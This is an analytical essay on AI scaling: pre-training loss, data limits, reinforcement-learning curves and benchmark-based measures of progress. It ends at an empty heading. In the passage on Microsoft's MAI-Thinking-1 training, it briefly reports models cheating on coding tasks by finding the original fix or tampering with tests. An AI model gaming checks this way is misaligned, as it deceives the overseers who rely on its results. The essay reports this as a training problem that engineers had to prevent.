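The chart can't prove that the scaling laws still hold. Raschka points out that it plots loss against date, and wishes it had used training compute instead. With Kaplan's exponent, reducing the loss from 0.91 to 0.76 would take about 37 times the compute. OpenAI may have used that much more compute, found better methods, or put more code into the training text, which would lower the loss on a test made of code.

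There are doubts about the measurement too. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which alone can shift the loss. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the graph might be an artifact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, because OpenAI acknowledges that it had little held-out text to test on.

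### Running out of text

The number of tokens in the table grows as fast as the number of parameters, and text is harder to get than chips. Amodei estimated that the internet contains hundreds of trillions of words, much of it repetitive or junk. The 140 trillion tokens in the last row would require a large share of the useful text.

In *Will we run out of data?* (2024), Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated the usable stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They expected models to train on all of it between 2026 and 2032, or sooner if companies kept training small models on extra text to make them cheap to run.

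The formula predicts that a lab limited to Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens could not get its loss below 1.853, even with an infinitely large model. A lab that increased model size and data together could reach that loss with about 16 times Chinchilla's compute. When the amount of text is fixed, extra compute only reduces the penalty for limited model size, which is already small.

Training on the same text again helps for a while. Hoffmann and colleagues mostly avoided repetition, and their formula applies to models that see each piece of text at most once, though Chinchilla itself went through Wikipedia more than three times. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) tested repetition and found that up to about four passes through the data were nearly as good as new text. Further passes helped less and eventually added nothing. Four passes through 300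 trillion tokens would be worth over a quadrillion new ones, so repetition could postpone the problem by about one step in the table.

Text written by models is the other obvious source, and the results depend heavily on how a lab uses it. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) describes a series of models, each trained largely on the output of the one before. The later models lost the rarer patterns in the original text and then degenerated. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) reports that keeping the human text and adding synthetic text to it avoided the collapse. Synthetic data is therefore a reasonable supplement, but this doesn't establish that a trillion synthetic tokens are as useful as a trillion human ones, which the formula would require.

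Amodei's thesis allows for a shortage of data, since he lists data among the things that matter. But OpenAI's pre-training loss fell fastest in 2026, the first year in which Epoch AI had thought text might run out, so whatever OpenAI was training on, a shortage of text hadn't stopped its progress.

### Loss and ability

Customers want working programs and correct answers from a model, not a low loss, and Kaplan and colleagues left open whether a lower loss would produce them. They wrote, "Smooth quantitative change can mask major qualitative improvements," and compared it to economic growth, which can be steady for decades without showing which technologies are behind it.

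Part of the difficulty is that steady improvement on the steps of a task can look like a sudden jump on the whole task. If a task has ten steps and all of them have to be right, a model that gets each step right 80% of the time completes the task 11% of the time. At 90% per step it completes the task 35% of the time, and at 99% it does so 90% of the time.

Averaging the loss over all tokens hides even more detail. Suppose one token in a thousand is the answer to a maths problem, and a model goes from giving the right answer a 1% chance to giving it 90%. The model would be far more useful for maths, but its average loss would fall by only 0.0045, less than a tenth of the gap between Gopher and Chinchilla. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) attributes failed forecasts of task performance both to this lost detail and to tasks behaving too differently for one type of curve to fit them all. Some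 improve steadily with scale, others level off, and a few get worse. The paper proposes training a neural network to make the forecast from the losses on individual tokens.

The gains can be uneven. Chinchilla beat Gopher in 51 of the 57 MMLU subjects, and scored 46% in college physics compared with Gopher's 34%. But in college mathematics it scored 32%, below Gopher's 37%. Despite its lower loss, Chinchilla also produced text about as toxic as Gopher's. This fits Amodei's remark that learning to predict text doesn't determine how a model behaves.

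Researchers have also tried to write scaling laws that directly predict performance on specific tasks. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) reexamined existing data on these laws and found that performance closely followed a linear trend only 39% of the time. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely alter the trend. In the other 61% of cases, models may still have improved with scale, but a straight line drawn through the results for small models would have given wrong predictions for large ones.

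Loss tracks ability much more closely when models share the same pre-training data. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites evidence that this holds even if researchers change the model's size, its architecture or the way it splits text into tokens. Researchers can easily keep the data the same in an experiment, but it differs between commercial models because companies keep trying to improve theirs.

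Companies also train their models further after pre-training, and the pre-training loss doesn't measure the effect of that later training. Mowshowitz reads OpenAI's record as showing little difference in pre-training between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which was released almost three years later. In his view, OpenAI's progress over that period came almost entirely from later training and the move to reasoning models.

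Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, still calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast a model's strength straight after pre-training. But loss does not reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of the post, lists some of the figures. GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. GPT-4.5 had a clearly lower loss, 0.876, but scored 137, below both o1 and o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet with almost the same loss scored 130, 133 and 140.

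Open-weight models provide a rough estimate of how much improvement pre-training loss misses. Ivanov compared open-weight reasoning models in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (November 2026). Among models with the same pre-training loss, ability had risen about half as fast as it had among the best open models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov wasn't sure the result would carry over to closed models such as Anthropic's. If it does, a complete plateau in pre-training loss would slow progress a great deal without stopping it.

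## Does reinforcement learning scale in the same way?

Reinforcement learning scales like pre-training up to a point. In published experiments, a model's score rises steadily as a lab multiplies the compute it uses for reinforcement learning. But each gain probably takes much more compute than a similar gain from pre-training, and any one training set-up seems to have a performance ceiling. It is also unclear how far the skills carry over to work that a computer can't grade.

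Patel pointed out to Amodei in February 2026 that pre-training had well-known public scaling laws and RL had none. Amodei replied that his hypothesis covered both. He said other companies had reported that scores on maths contests were log-linear in the length of training, and that Anthropic saw the same pattern in "a wide variety of RL tasks", but he gave no figures. In a log-linear relationship, each tenfold increase in training adds the same number of points, so if one takes a model from 40% to 55%, the next should take it to 70%.

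### The GPT-1 analogy

Amodei also expects RL to produce general skill once the tasks are varied enough. He saw pre-training do this when OpenAI moved from GPT-1's narrow literary text to the wider range of web pages used for GPT-2. OpenAI had measured how well GPT-1 predicted many other kinds of text and found that getting better at predicting fiction did little to improve those predictions.

Amodei thinks RL is now going through the same change, as labs move beyond contest maths. This training could plausibly generalize because some habits, such as checking a result or trying another approach after a failure, help with almost any task. Across thousands of different tasks, those habits earn more reward than tricks that suit one kind of problem, and a model that has them can use them on tasks it wasn't trained on. Amodei told Patel that Anthropic isn't trying to cover every skill with RL,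 just as it doesn't try to show a model every possible sentence in pre-training.

The analogy has some weak points. GPT-2 was also more than ten times the size of GPT-1, so more varied text can't explain all of the improvement. And OpenAI could collect varied text by following links, whereas somebody has to build varied RL tasks, each with a problem, an environment and a way to grade the result.

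Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), the technical report on the company's first in-house reasoning model, shows how much work this takes even in software, where programmers have already written many of the tests. The team started with 102 million proposed code changes from GitHub. It kept the 4.87 million that came with tests and a linked description of the problem, and used an AI agent to rebuild the software around each one. About one in 380 of the original changes, or 265,617, were left after checks that the tests ran reliably and that the original fix passed them. The team also had to stop the model from cheating by searching the internet for the original fix, finding it in the project's history, or tampering with the tests.

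### The public curves

OpenAI published the first well-known curves in September 2024, when it announced o1 with a chart of scores on AIME, an American contest for strong high-school students. Every AIME answer is a whole number, so a program can mark it. In the October 2025 essay *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord estimated the values from OpenAI's charts. o1's score rose from about 33% to 66% with a hundredfold increase in RL compute. A later chart, on another version of AIME, covered o1 and its successor o3. Scores on that chart rose from about 26% to 88% with a 10,000-fold increase. In both charts, scores rose by about 16 points for each tenfold increase.

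That supports Amodei's description, but OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, so outsiders could see only the ratios between amounts of compute. The trend also can't continue on AIME, because another tenfold increase in compute at that rate would take o3 past 100%. AIME scores are now close to the maximum, with Microsoft AI reporting 97% on the 2025 contest. A lab that wants to keep measuring the trend has to move to a harder test, where the slope may be different.

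Other companies reported similar curves in 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes log-linear growth on the training tasks and smooth improvement on tasks held back from training. Meta reports increases in both the share of problems solved on one attempt and the share solved at least once in 16 attempts. Microsoft AI reports log-linear gains over thousands of training steps.

However, Microsoft's engineers changed the training recipe along the way, so compute was only one of the things that kept the scores rising. They raised the maximum answer length in stages from 8,000 tokens to 128,000, so a late step could use much more compute than an early one. They also swapped in newer base models. When small numerical errors built up and wrecked a run, they trained a fresh copy on about a million of the model's own past solutions and continued from there. These crashes fit Amodei's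 thesis well, since numerical stability is on his list.

RL can also be predictable outside language models, which matters because Amodei's 2017 hypothesis was about games and robots as well. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that in two video games, Starpilot and Craftax, formulas fitted to small runs accurately predicted runs with up to 100 times the compute. Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against each other, were much more predictable than the average game score.

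### A straight line or an S-curve?

The most detailed public study of RL on language models found a curve that flattens. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on maths problems. They took a set of about 53,000 problems, held back 1,000 of them, and regularly tested the model on those, with 16 attempts at each. They fitted the results with this formula:

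R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

R is the share of attempts that succeed after compute C, R₀ is the share at the start, and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets the curve's steepness. The curve is S-shaped when plotted against the logarithm of compute, with a slow start, a nearly straight middle and a flat top.

In their longest run, of 100,000 GPU-hours, Khatri and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the first half and used it to predict the second. The curve gave a ceiling of 64.5%, and the model leveled off near 65%. A power law of the kind researchers use for pre-training, fitted to the same first half, gave a ceiling of 100%. When Khatri's team left out the first 5,000 GPU-hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 74%, while the S-curve's did not change.

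A made-up example shows why early results may not reveal which kind of curve a lab's model is following. Suppose the model's true curve starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 80%, and reaches its halfway point at 1,000 GPU-hours, with B equal to 0.5. The middle column gives values from a straight line through the results at 100 and 10,000 GPU-hours.

| GPU-hours | Log-linear prediction | S-curve |
|---|---|---|
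| 100 | 34.4% | 34.4% |
| 316 | 42.2% | 41.6% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 3,160 | 57.8% | 58.4% |
| 10,000 | 65.6% | 65.6% |
| 100,000 | 81.2% | 74.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 96.8% | 78.2% |

Over the first hundredfold increase in compute, which looks much like the o1 chart, the two differ by at most about 0.6 points, and repeated runs of the same recipe can easily vary by more than that. At a million GPU-hours, the two are almost 19 points apart.

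The same thing happens with real models. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba, and fitted both kinds of curve to the first 200 steps. The fits were often nearly indistinguishable. They then continued training to step 350, using almost twice the compute. The version trained only on maths stayed closer to the straight line, but the one trained on maths and code began to level off, and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores. They also proved that, in a simplified model of RL, both kinds of curve approximate the same process over a limited range of compute.

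So the log-linear curves Amodei cites don't rule out a ceiling. But the ceiling Khatri and colleagues measured applies to one model trained repeatedly on one set of problems, and a lab can change both. A larger model beat the 8-billion-parameter model's best result using a sixth as much RL compute. Letting the model write longer solutions also raised the ceiling. A company that keeps enlarging the model and adding harder problems moves from one S-curve to the next, and its overall results could look like a straight line for a long time.

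The choice of method also affected the ceiling. Doing the last layer's arithmetic at higher precision raised it from 52% to 61% in one comparison, and better loss functions also raised it a lot. Amodei's list covers numerical problems and objectives, but researchers still had to find these fixes. However, once Khatri and colleagues had combined their best choices into one recipe, undoing any single one barely changed the ceiling and mostly slowed progress toward it. That result is closer to Amodei's view that no particular trick matters much.

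### What does an RL gain cost?

Pre-training and RL can both improve steadily and still differ enormously in price. Ord argues that they do, in an estimate with two steps.

The first step compares RL with inference. In the o1 charts, letting the model think for 100 times as long raised its score from about 20% to 80%. At the slope of the training chart, the same improvement would take 10,000 times the RL compute, so RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain. The second step uses estimates by the researcher Andy Jones and by Epoch AI that about 1,000 times more inference improves performance as much as about 100 times more training. Each jump from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took roughly 100 times more pre-training compute, which is equivalent to about 1,000 times more inference. Matching one such jump with RL alone would take a millionfold increase in RL compute.

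The reason may be that the model learns so little from each attempt. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit of information, however long the attempt. A token of text can supply up to 16 bits early in pre-training and a few bits later on, according to Ord's companion essay, *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. A model that writes a 10,000-token solution and learns only that it failed gets at most one bit, while reading 10,000 tokens of text could give it tens of thousands. Those bits aren't equally useful, though, because many of the bits in text concern things like an author's choice of synonym, while the bit from RL indicates whether the model completed the task.

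RL still looked cheap to scale at first because labs had spent so little on it. In Ord's illustration, if RL adds 1% to the cost of pre-training, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total cost by only about 9%. Once RL costs as much as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. xAI suggested in July 2025 that its Grok 4 model had reached that point. Ord expected perhaps one more cheap jump after GPT-5, and thought AI companies might then no longer be able to turn more compute into more intelligence.

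The millionfold figure is very rough because it rests on one maths contest, charts with missing numbers, and a conversion between training and inference that may not hold for reasoning models. If RL needed 1.5 tenfold increases for each one in inference, instead of two, the figure would be about 30,000. That is still huge, so the broad point holds even if the estimate is fairly far off.

Ord's pessimistic conclusion is weaker, because a lab can scale pre-training alongside RL. If three tenfold increases in RL compute produce the same gain as one in pre-training, as in Ord's ratio, and the two kinds of gain add up, a lab does best by spending a quarter of its training compute on RL and growing both together. Each tenfold increase in total compute then brings a third more improvement than it would in pre-training alone. On these figures, RL's contribution is modest but continues as compute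 grows.

An experiment with chess points the same way. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, pre-trained small models on human games, gave them examples of reasoning written as chess moves, and then used RL on puzzles that earned a reward only if every move was right. They tried 36 combinations of pre-training and RL. Models with more pre-training improved faster during RL and were stronger after the same amount of it. A smaller test with a 1-billion-parameter language model and maths problems showed the same link between pre-training and the speed of RL. In the chess experiment, the best share of compute for RL grew with the total budget. Their fitted formula projected a rise from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million, close to the quarter implied by Ord's ratio. The agreement may be a coincidence,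 since these models used a tiny fraction of the compute of a commercial one.

Ord also wrote that pre-training had stalled, which was one of his premises, but OpenAI's pre-training loss has fallen much faster since February 2026 than in the years before. If stronger base models make RL more effective, as in the chess experiment, then progress in pre-training would improve models both directly and through RL. Labs may also have found more efficient RL methods since 2025, but they publish too little for outsiders to tell how much compute these save.

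This still does not support a literal reading of Amodei's remark that Anthropic is seeing "the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training". The two curves have a similar shape over the range that labs have published, but on the best available estimate, RL and pre-training need very different amounts of compute for the same improvement.

### Why build an environment for every skill?

Rich Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. Patel, who had interviewed Sutton, put a version of this objection to Amodei, warning that Sutton might phrase it differently. Patel said people don't need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn Excel, PowerPoint or a web browser. If models need them, he said, it hints that "we are actually lacking a core human learning algorithm" and that the industry is scaling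 the wrong thing.

Amodei said that the issue was not specific to RL, because pre-training also takes far more text than any person reads. A model starts as random numbers, whereas a person is born with a brain that evolution has already shaped, with regions wired to particular senses and muscles. He therefore placed pre-training and RL somewhere between evolution and a person's lifetime learning. He placed a model's learning from the text in front of it, which doesn't change its weights, between a person's long-term and short-term learning.

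This argument accounts well for the amount of training a model needs. People don't count hundreds of millions of years of evolution when they say that a child learns quickly, so it would be unfair to count all of a model's pre-training when judging how quickly it learns.

The comparison with evolution doesn't explain why labs train models in simulated office software, though. Evolution produced a brain that can learn Excel in an afternoon, and a lab that had produced the equivalent wouldn't need the simulations. The human genome also holds less than a gigabyte of information, which is too little to store many specific skills. Much of what evolution passed on must therefore be a way of learning, which models lack, according to the objection.

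Patel pressed this point, asking why companies pay others to build environments that teach models to use Slack if models can already learn so well from the material in front of them. Amodei returned to generalization, saying that labs want variety in the training and don't care about any specific skill for its own sake. That answer is reasonable, and it can be tested. If he is right, a model should need fewer new environments over time to learn each new tool.

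The strongest evidence on his side comes from ARC-AGI-3, a test in which the player has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by trial and error. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. The model turned what it saw into compact logical rules and invented its own shorthand to keep track of them. It scored 99.9% when the software preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, and 62.7% when it had to rely on notes it chose to keep.

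Sutton's objection, as Patel stated it, is therefore weaker than it was in February. After enormously expensive training, a model can now learn at least some new things as efficiently as a person. It may still not learn the way humans do, but a customer just needs it to learn the job. However, games give quick, clear feedback, which much office work doesn't, and playing them doesn't change the model's weights.

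### Does skill in one subject help in another?

If the GPT-1 analogy is right, narrow RL should transfer poorly and broad RL should transfer well. There is good evidence that narrow RL transfers poorly. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma-3-12B on the same 48,000 maths problems. Both got better at maths, but on many tasks outside maths and coding, one model improved and the other got worse. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training made it better at code but not better in general.

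They also found that RL reduced the number of distinct strategies Qwen used, from an average of 3.24 per question to 2.66, across 240 questions with 16 attempts at each. After RL, about 13% of its answers used a strategy that hadn't appeared in any of the original model's 16 attempts at that question, although some of these strategies might have appeared with more attempts. RL seems to work largely by making a model favor some of the strategies it already has. That would explain the uneven transfer, because a strategy that RL discourages in maths may be the one that another task needs.

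If RL only selected from a model's existing strategies, pre-training would also set the limit on what RL could achieve. Consistent with this, Cheng and colleagues found that after RL the models often solved more problems at the first attempt but fewer when allowed 1,024 attempts. One exception was BoxNet, a planning puzzle that the original Qwen rarely solved, where maths training raised the share solved within 1,024 attempts from 34% to 51%. In the chess experiment, Shen and colleagues found that RL on hard puzzles raised the probability of correct moves that the model had given less than a 5% chance, but also reinforced wrong moves.

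Evidence on the second half, broad RL, comes mainly from companies and is less detailed. Microsoft AI found that training on maths, science and contest programming as part of the mix made the model better at software projects and tool use. Training on those longer tasks neither helped nor harmed its maths and science. Meta saw steady gains on problems outside the training set, but such problems can still be very similar to those in it. These results are encouraging for Amodei, but they don't show the sudden broadening he remembers from GPT-2.

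### Work that a computer can't mark

A program or a reference solution can check the answers to all of these tasks. Amodei's one "fundamental uncertainty" is about tasks that can't be checked this way, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. Patel said this doubt seemed to show a lack of faith in generalization, because people get good at both kinds of task. Amodei answered that he was almost sure precisely because "we already see substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't." He gave no example at that point. When Patel argued that even software engineering includes parts that are hard to verify, Amodei mentioned design documents and said models were already pretty good at writing comments in code.

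The models have since become very good at work that can be checked. In its *GPT-6 Astra* launch post, OpenAI reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and that it had already helped to solve long-standing open problems.

Models have been much worse at judging research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether they can tell which of two AI safety proposals experienced researchers would prefer. An earlier Claude model wrote the proposals. Four researchers scored each group of proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their scores. The benchmark includes only the 92 pairs in which the researchers felt confident and the scores differed by at least two points.

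The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human expert and 50% for random guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on tests of practical, multi-step work. This suggests that skill at checkable tasks does not carry over reliably to this kind of judgment.

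With only 92 pairs, though, the margin of error is about 10 points, so even Fable 5's result is barely distinguishable from guessing. The models may also have had too little chance to reason. One commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* estimated that the researchers spent about 10 minutes on each proposal, and noted that Fable 5 used very few tokens and apparently had no web search. Fable 5 did better on 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, scoring 69%. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when both proposals answered the same question, models gave too much weight to how closely each one answered it.

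The test also measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong about which research will succeed. A model that predicted success better than the experts would lose points where it disagreed with them. Nothing suggests that this explains the low scores, but only the results of the research could rule it out.

TASTE covers one narrow kind of judgment, and other kinds may be improving. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessors at deciding whether to ask about an unclear instruction or make a sensible assumption. The contrast between FrontierMath and TASTE is compatible with some transfer, since models could be improving at both kinds of work, but much faster where a computer can mark the answers. The contrast is still some evidence against the idea that progress on checkable work will soon bring open-ended work up to the same level.

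Besides relying on transfer, labs can reward open-ended work directly, using human ratings or another AI as the judge. Amodei's list explicitly allows for such subjective rewards. But it is hard to get ratings good enough to learn from. The researchers recruited by Baig and colleagues agreed on which proposal was better only 53% of the time before they talked to each other. Agreement rose to 68% after discussion and after filtering for strong confidence, but each label took several experts' time, whereas marking a maths answer with a program takes almost no time.

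## Has progress slowed down?

AI models were still improving quickly on the main public measures when Amodei spoke to the FT in April 2026, and they improved at least as fast over the following seven months. But those measures consist mostly of tasks that a computer can mark, and it is much less clear that models have become more useful at work as quickly.

Pre-training, one part of the process, brought disappointing gains in 2024 and 2025, and many people took this temporary slowdown for the end of the whole trend.

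### The "wall" of November 2024

In November 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, was a smaller improvement on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been on GPT-3. Some employees said it wasn't reliably better at programming. A few days later, Bloomberg reported similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied on X that "there is no wall".

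The reports were probably right about pre-training, since OpenAI's loss fell only slowly until February 2026. OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, and Altman warned that it was giant and expensive and wouldn't crush benchmarks. Developers paid 30 times as much for input text as with GPT-4o. Within two months OpenAI announced it would stop offering them the model.

GPT-4.5 was still a clear improvement on its predecessors. It scored 138 on an Epoch AI scale that combines the results of many tests, nine points above the first GPT-4o. But OpenAI's reasoning model o1, released two months earlier, had already scored 143. The labs had found a cheaper way to improve their models, by adding reinforcement learning, just as the press was reporting that the old way no longer produced worthwhile gains.

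### Sutskever's "age of research"

Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI co-founder who had encouraged Amodei's early belief in scaling, became the best-known proponent of the view that scaling was reaching its limits. He told Reuters in November 2024 that the gains from scaling up pre-training had plateaued. He called the 2010s "the age of scaling" and said researchers were now back in an age of "wonder and discovery". At the NeurIPS conference a month later, he compared data to fossil fuel because there is only one internet, and said that pre-training as people knew it would end.

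On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2025, Ilya Sutskever revised his dates for the age of scaling to 2020 through 2025. He said an age of research with very big computers would follow, and he doubted that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform what models can do.

His prediction about pre-training has done badly so far. The loss of OpenAI's models fell about seven times faster after February 2026 than before. His other argument, that models generalize much worse than people, is harder to settle. He complained that models did brilliantly on tests, but when asked to fix a bug they introduced a second one, and when asked to fix that they brought back the first. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. In July, Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test based on a complex board game, and AI struggled to learn from experience on it. But later that year, GPT-6 Astra learned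 the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 in fewer actions than the median human.

Sutskever also has a stake in the question. He runs Safe Superintelligence, a research company with far less compute than OpenAI or Anthropic, so he would benefit from a return to the age of research, much as Amodei benefits if scaling keeps working.

### GPT-5 and the AAAI survey

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users were disappointed. The name had led people to expect a leap like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. GPT-5 scored 150 on Epoch AI's scale, only three points above o3, which OpenAI had released in April, but 24 points above the original GPT-4. OpenAI had released so many models between GPT-4 and GPT-5 that no single step looked large.

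Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought there were reasonably good arguments for expecting much faster progress in 2025. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he concluded that progress had probably been somewhat faster than the historical rate, but not much faster. Several training runs much bigger than GPT-4's, including GPT-5's, had not produced a very large jump. This disappointed people who expected an explosion, but it was not evidence of a plateau.

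In a 2025 survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of 475 respondents, most of them academics, thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce artificial general intelligence. The question was about where scaling would eventually lead, so a researcher could expect ten more years of steady improvement and still answer "unlikely". The result therefore counts against Amodei's predicted "country of geniuses". It is weak evidence about whether progress had slowed, though people often cite it as a sign that experts saw progress stalling.

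### METR's time horizons

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of AI progress, the time horizon. A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model itself usually spends much less time on them.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt each task, and uses the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. The model attempts every task six times. METR fits a curve to the results to estimate the model's chance of success at each task length. The time horizon is the length at which that chance is 50%.

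Suppose a model succeeds on 90% of attempts at 15-minute tasks and 50% at two-hour tasks. Its 50% horizon is two hours. The curve through those two points predicts about 19% success on eight-hour tasks and 80% on tasks of about 32 minutes, so the horizon depends heavily on how reliable you need the model to be.

From 2019 to early 2025, the horizon doubled about every seven months. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025, and by November 2026 Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reported it as four months. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) looked at other kinds of work, including self-driving and operating a computer, and found similarly exponential trends but very different horizons.

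Forecasters have underestimated the pace of progress. In January 2026, when the leading model, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, Ajeya Cotra guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she was reporting about 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two and a half months after Opus 4.5.

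That estimate came with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, because the test had too few hard tasks. When a model succeeds at nearly every task, the data give little indication of the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50%. METR (2026) enlarged the test to 228 tasks in January, of which 31 would take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest. In May, when METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

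In April 2026, the METR chart was good evidence that progress hadn't slowed as of about February, but poor evidence about the newest models. METR added much longer tasks in November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that abilities relevant to AI research were still growing fast and becoming harder to measure. In a separate assessment, METR (2026) called Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks.

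The trend holds up under a fair amount of statistical checking. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the blogger ErnestScribbler, allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were much less certain, because a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3.

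A constant doubling time needn't mean constant progress, though. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) dropped METR's assumption that each doubling in human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. He found that between about two and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder. Increasing a model's time horizon from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. From GPT-4 to o1, the leading models' time horizons rose through most of the easier range, so some of the apparent acceleration in 2024 may be an artifact. The doublings since then have all been in the harder range, which makes a hidden slowdown less likely.

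None of this shows how long the trend will last. METR says it hasn't fit an S-curve because it has seen no evidence of slowing. Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is more cautious than he was at lunch. In The Decoder's *Anthropic President Daniela Amodei says "the exponential continues until it doesn't"*, she recalls that every year the team thought the pace couldn't continue, and says it isn't guaranteed to.

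### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Any single test eventually becomes too easy. The Epoch AI scale mentioned above, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), gets around this by linking many tests together. Each test has a difficulty D and a slope α, each model has a capability C, and the expected score is

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A statistical fit finds the values that best explain all the known results. Older and newer models are tested on different benchmarks, but some models took both sets, so all of them can be compared on one scale. Epoch AI sets the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

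The points have no natural unit, but on any one test, a gain of a given number of points always multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor. A straight line on the index therefore means exponential growth in those odds. The pace before the interview, taking the best model at each date, was as follows:

| Period | From | To | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to June 2024 | GPT-4 (126.2) | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | 3 |
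| June to December 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (130.0) | o1 (142.7) | 26 |
| December 2024 to August 2025 | o1 (142.7) | GPT-5 (150.0) | 11 |
| August 2025 to April 2026 | GPT-5 (150.0) | GPT-5.5 Pro (161.7) | 17 |

These rates are rough, since most scores carry an error of two or three points and the periods are short. GPT-4 went almost a year without a clear successor, so people had some reason to suspect that progress had stalled, but they began to say so during the fastest rise in the table. Epoch AI estimates that progress sped up by 90% in April 2024. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen steadily at about 14 points a year, compared with six for models without reasoning.

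The months right after the interview were the slowest since GPT-5. GPT-5.5 Pro came out on April 23 with 161.7 points, and by early August the record was only 162.5, held by Claude Fable 5. The trend would have added about four points. The shortfall was well within the margin of error and didn't last. Lee gives GPT-6 Astra a score of 166 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, and Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November, according to Globaia.

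That is a gain of about 12 points in under seven months, compared with the eight the trend predicts. Epoch AI recalculates old scores whenever it adds tests, which can shift them by a few points. GPT-4 scores 126 in the table, but 122 in the version where Fable 5.2 scores 174. The recent rise also depends heavily on one model, and Globaia asks whether the November jump is a one-off. In a different index, reported in Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), Fable 5.2 also leads, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores five points higher than GPT-6 Astra.

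In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its own index had risen at a steady rate, with no significant speed-up from using AI to do research, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more compute and investment. The steady rate supports Amodei's "nothing slowing down" but not the idea that AI is speeding up its own progress.

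### From exam questions to open problems

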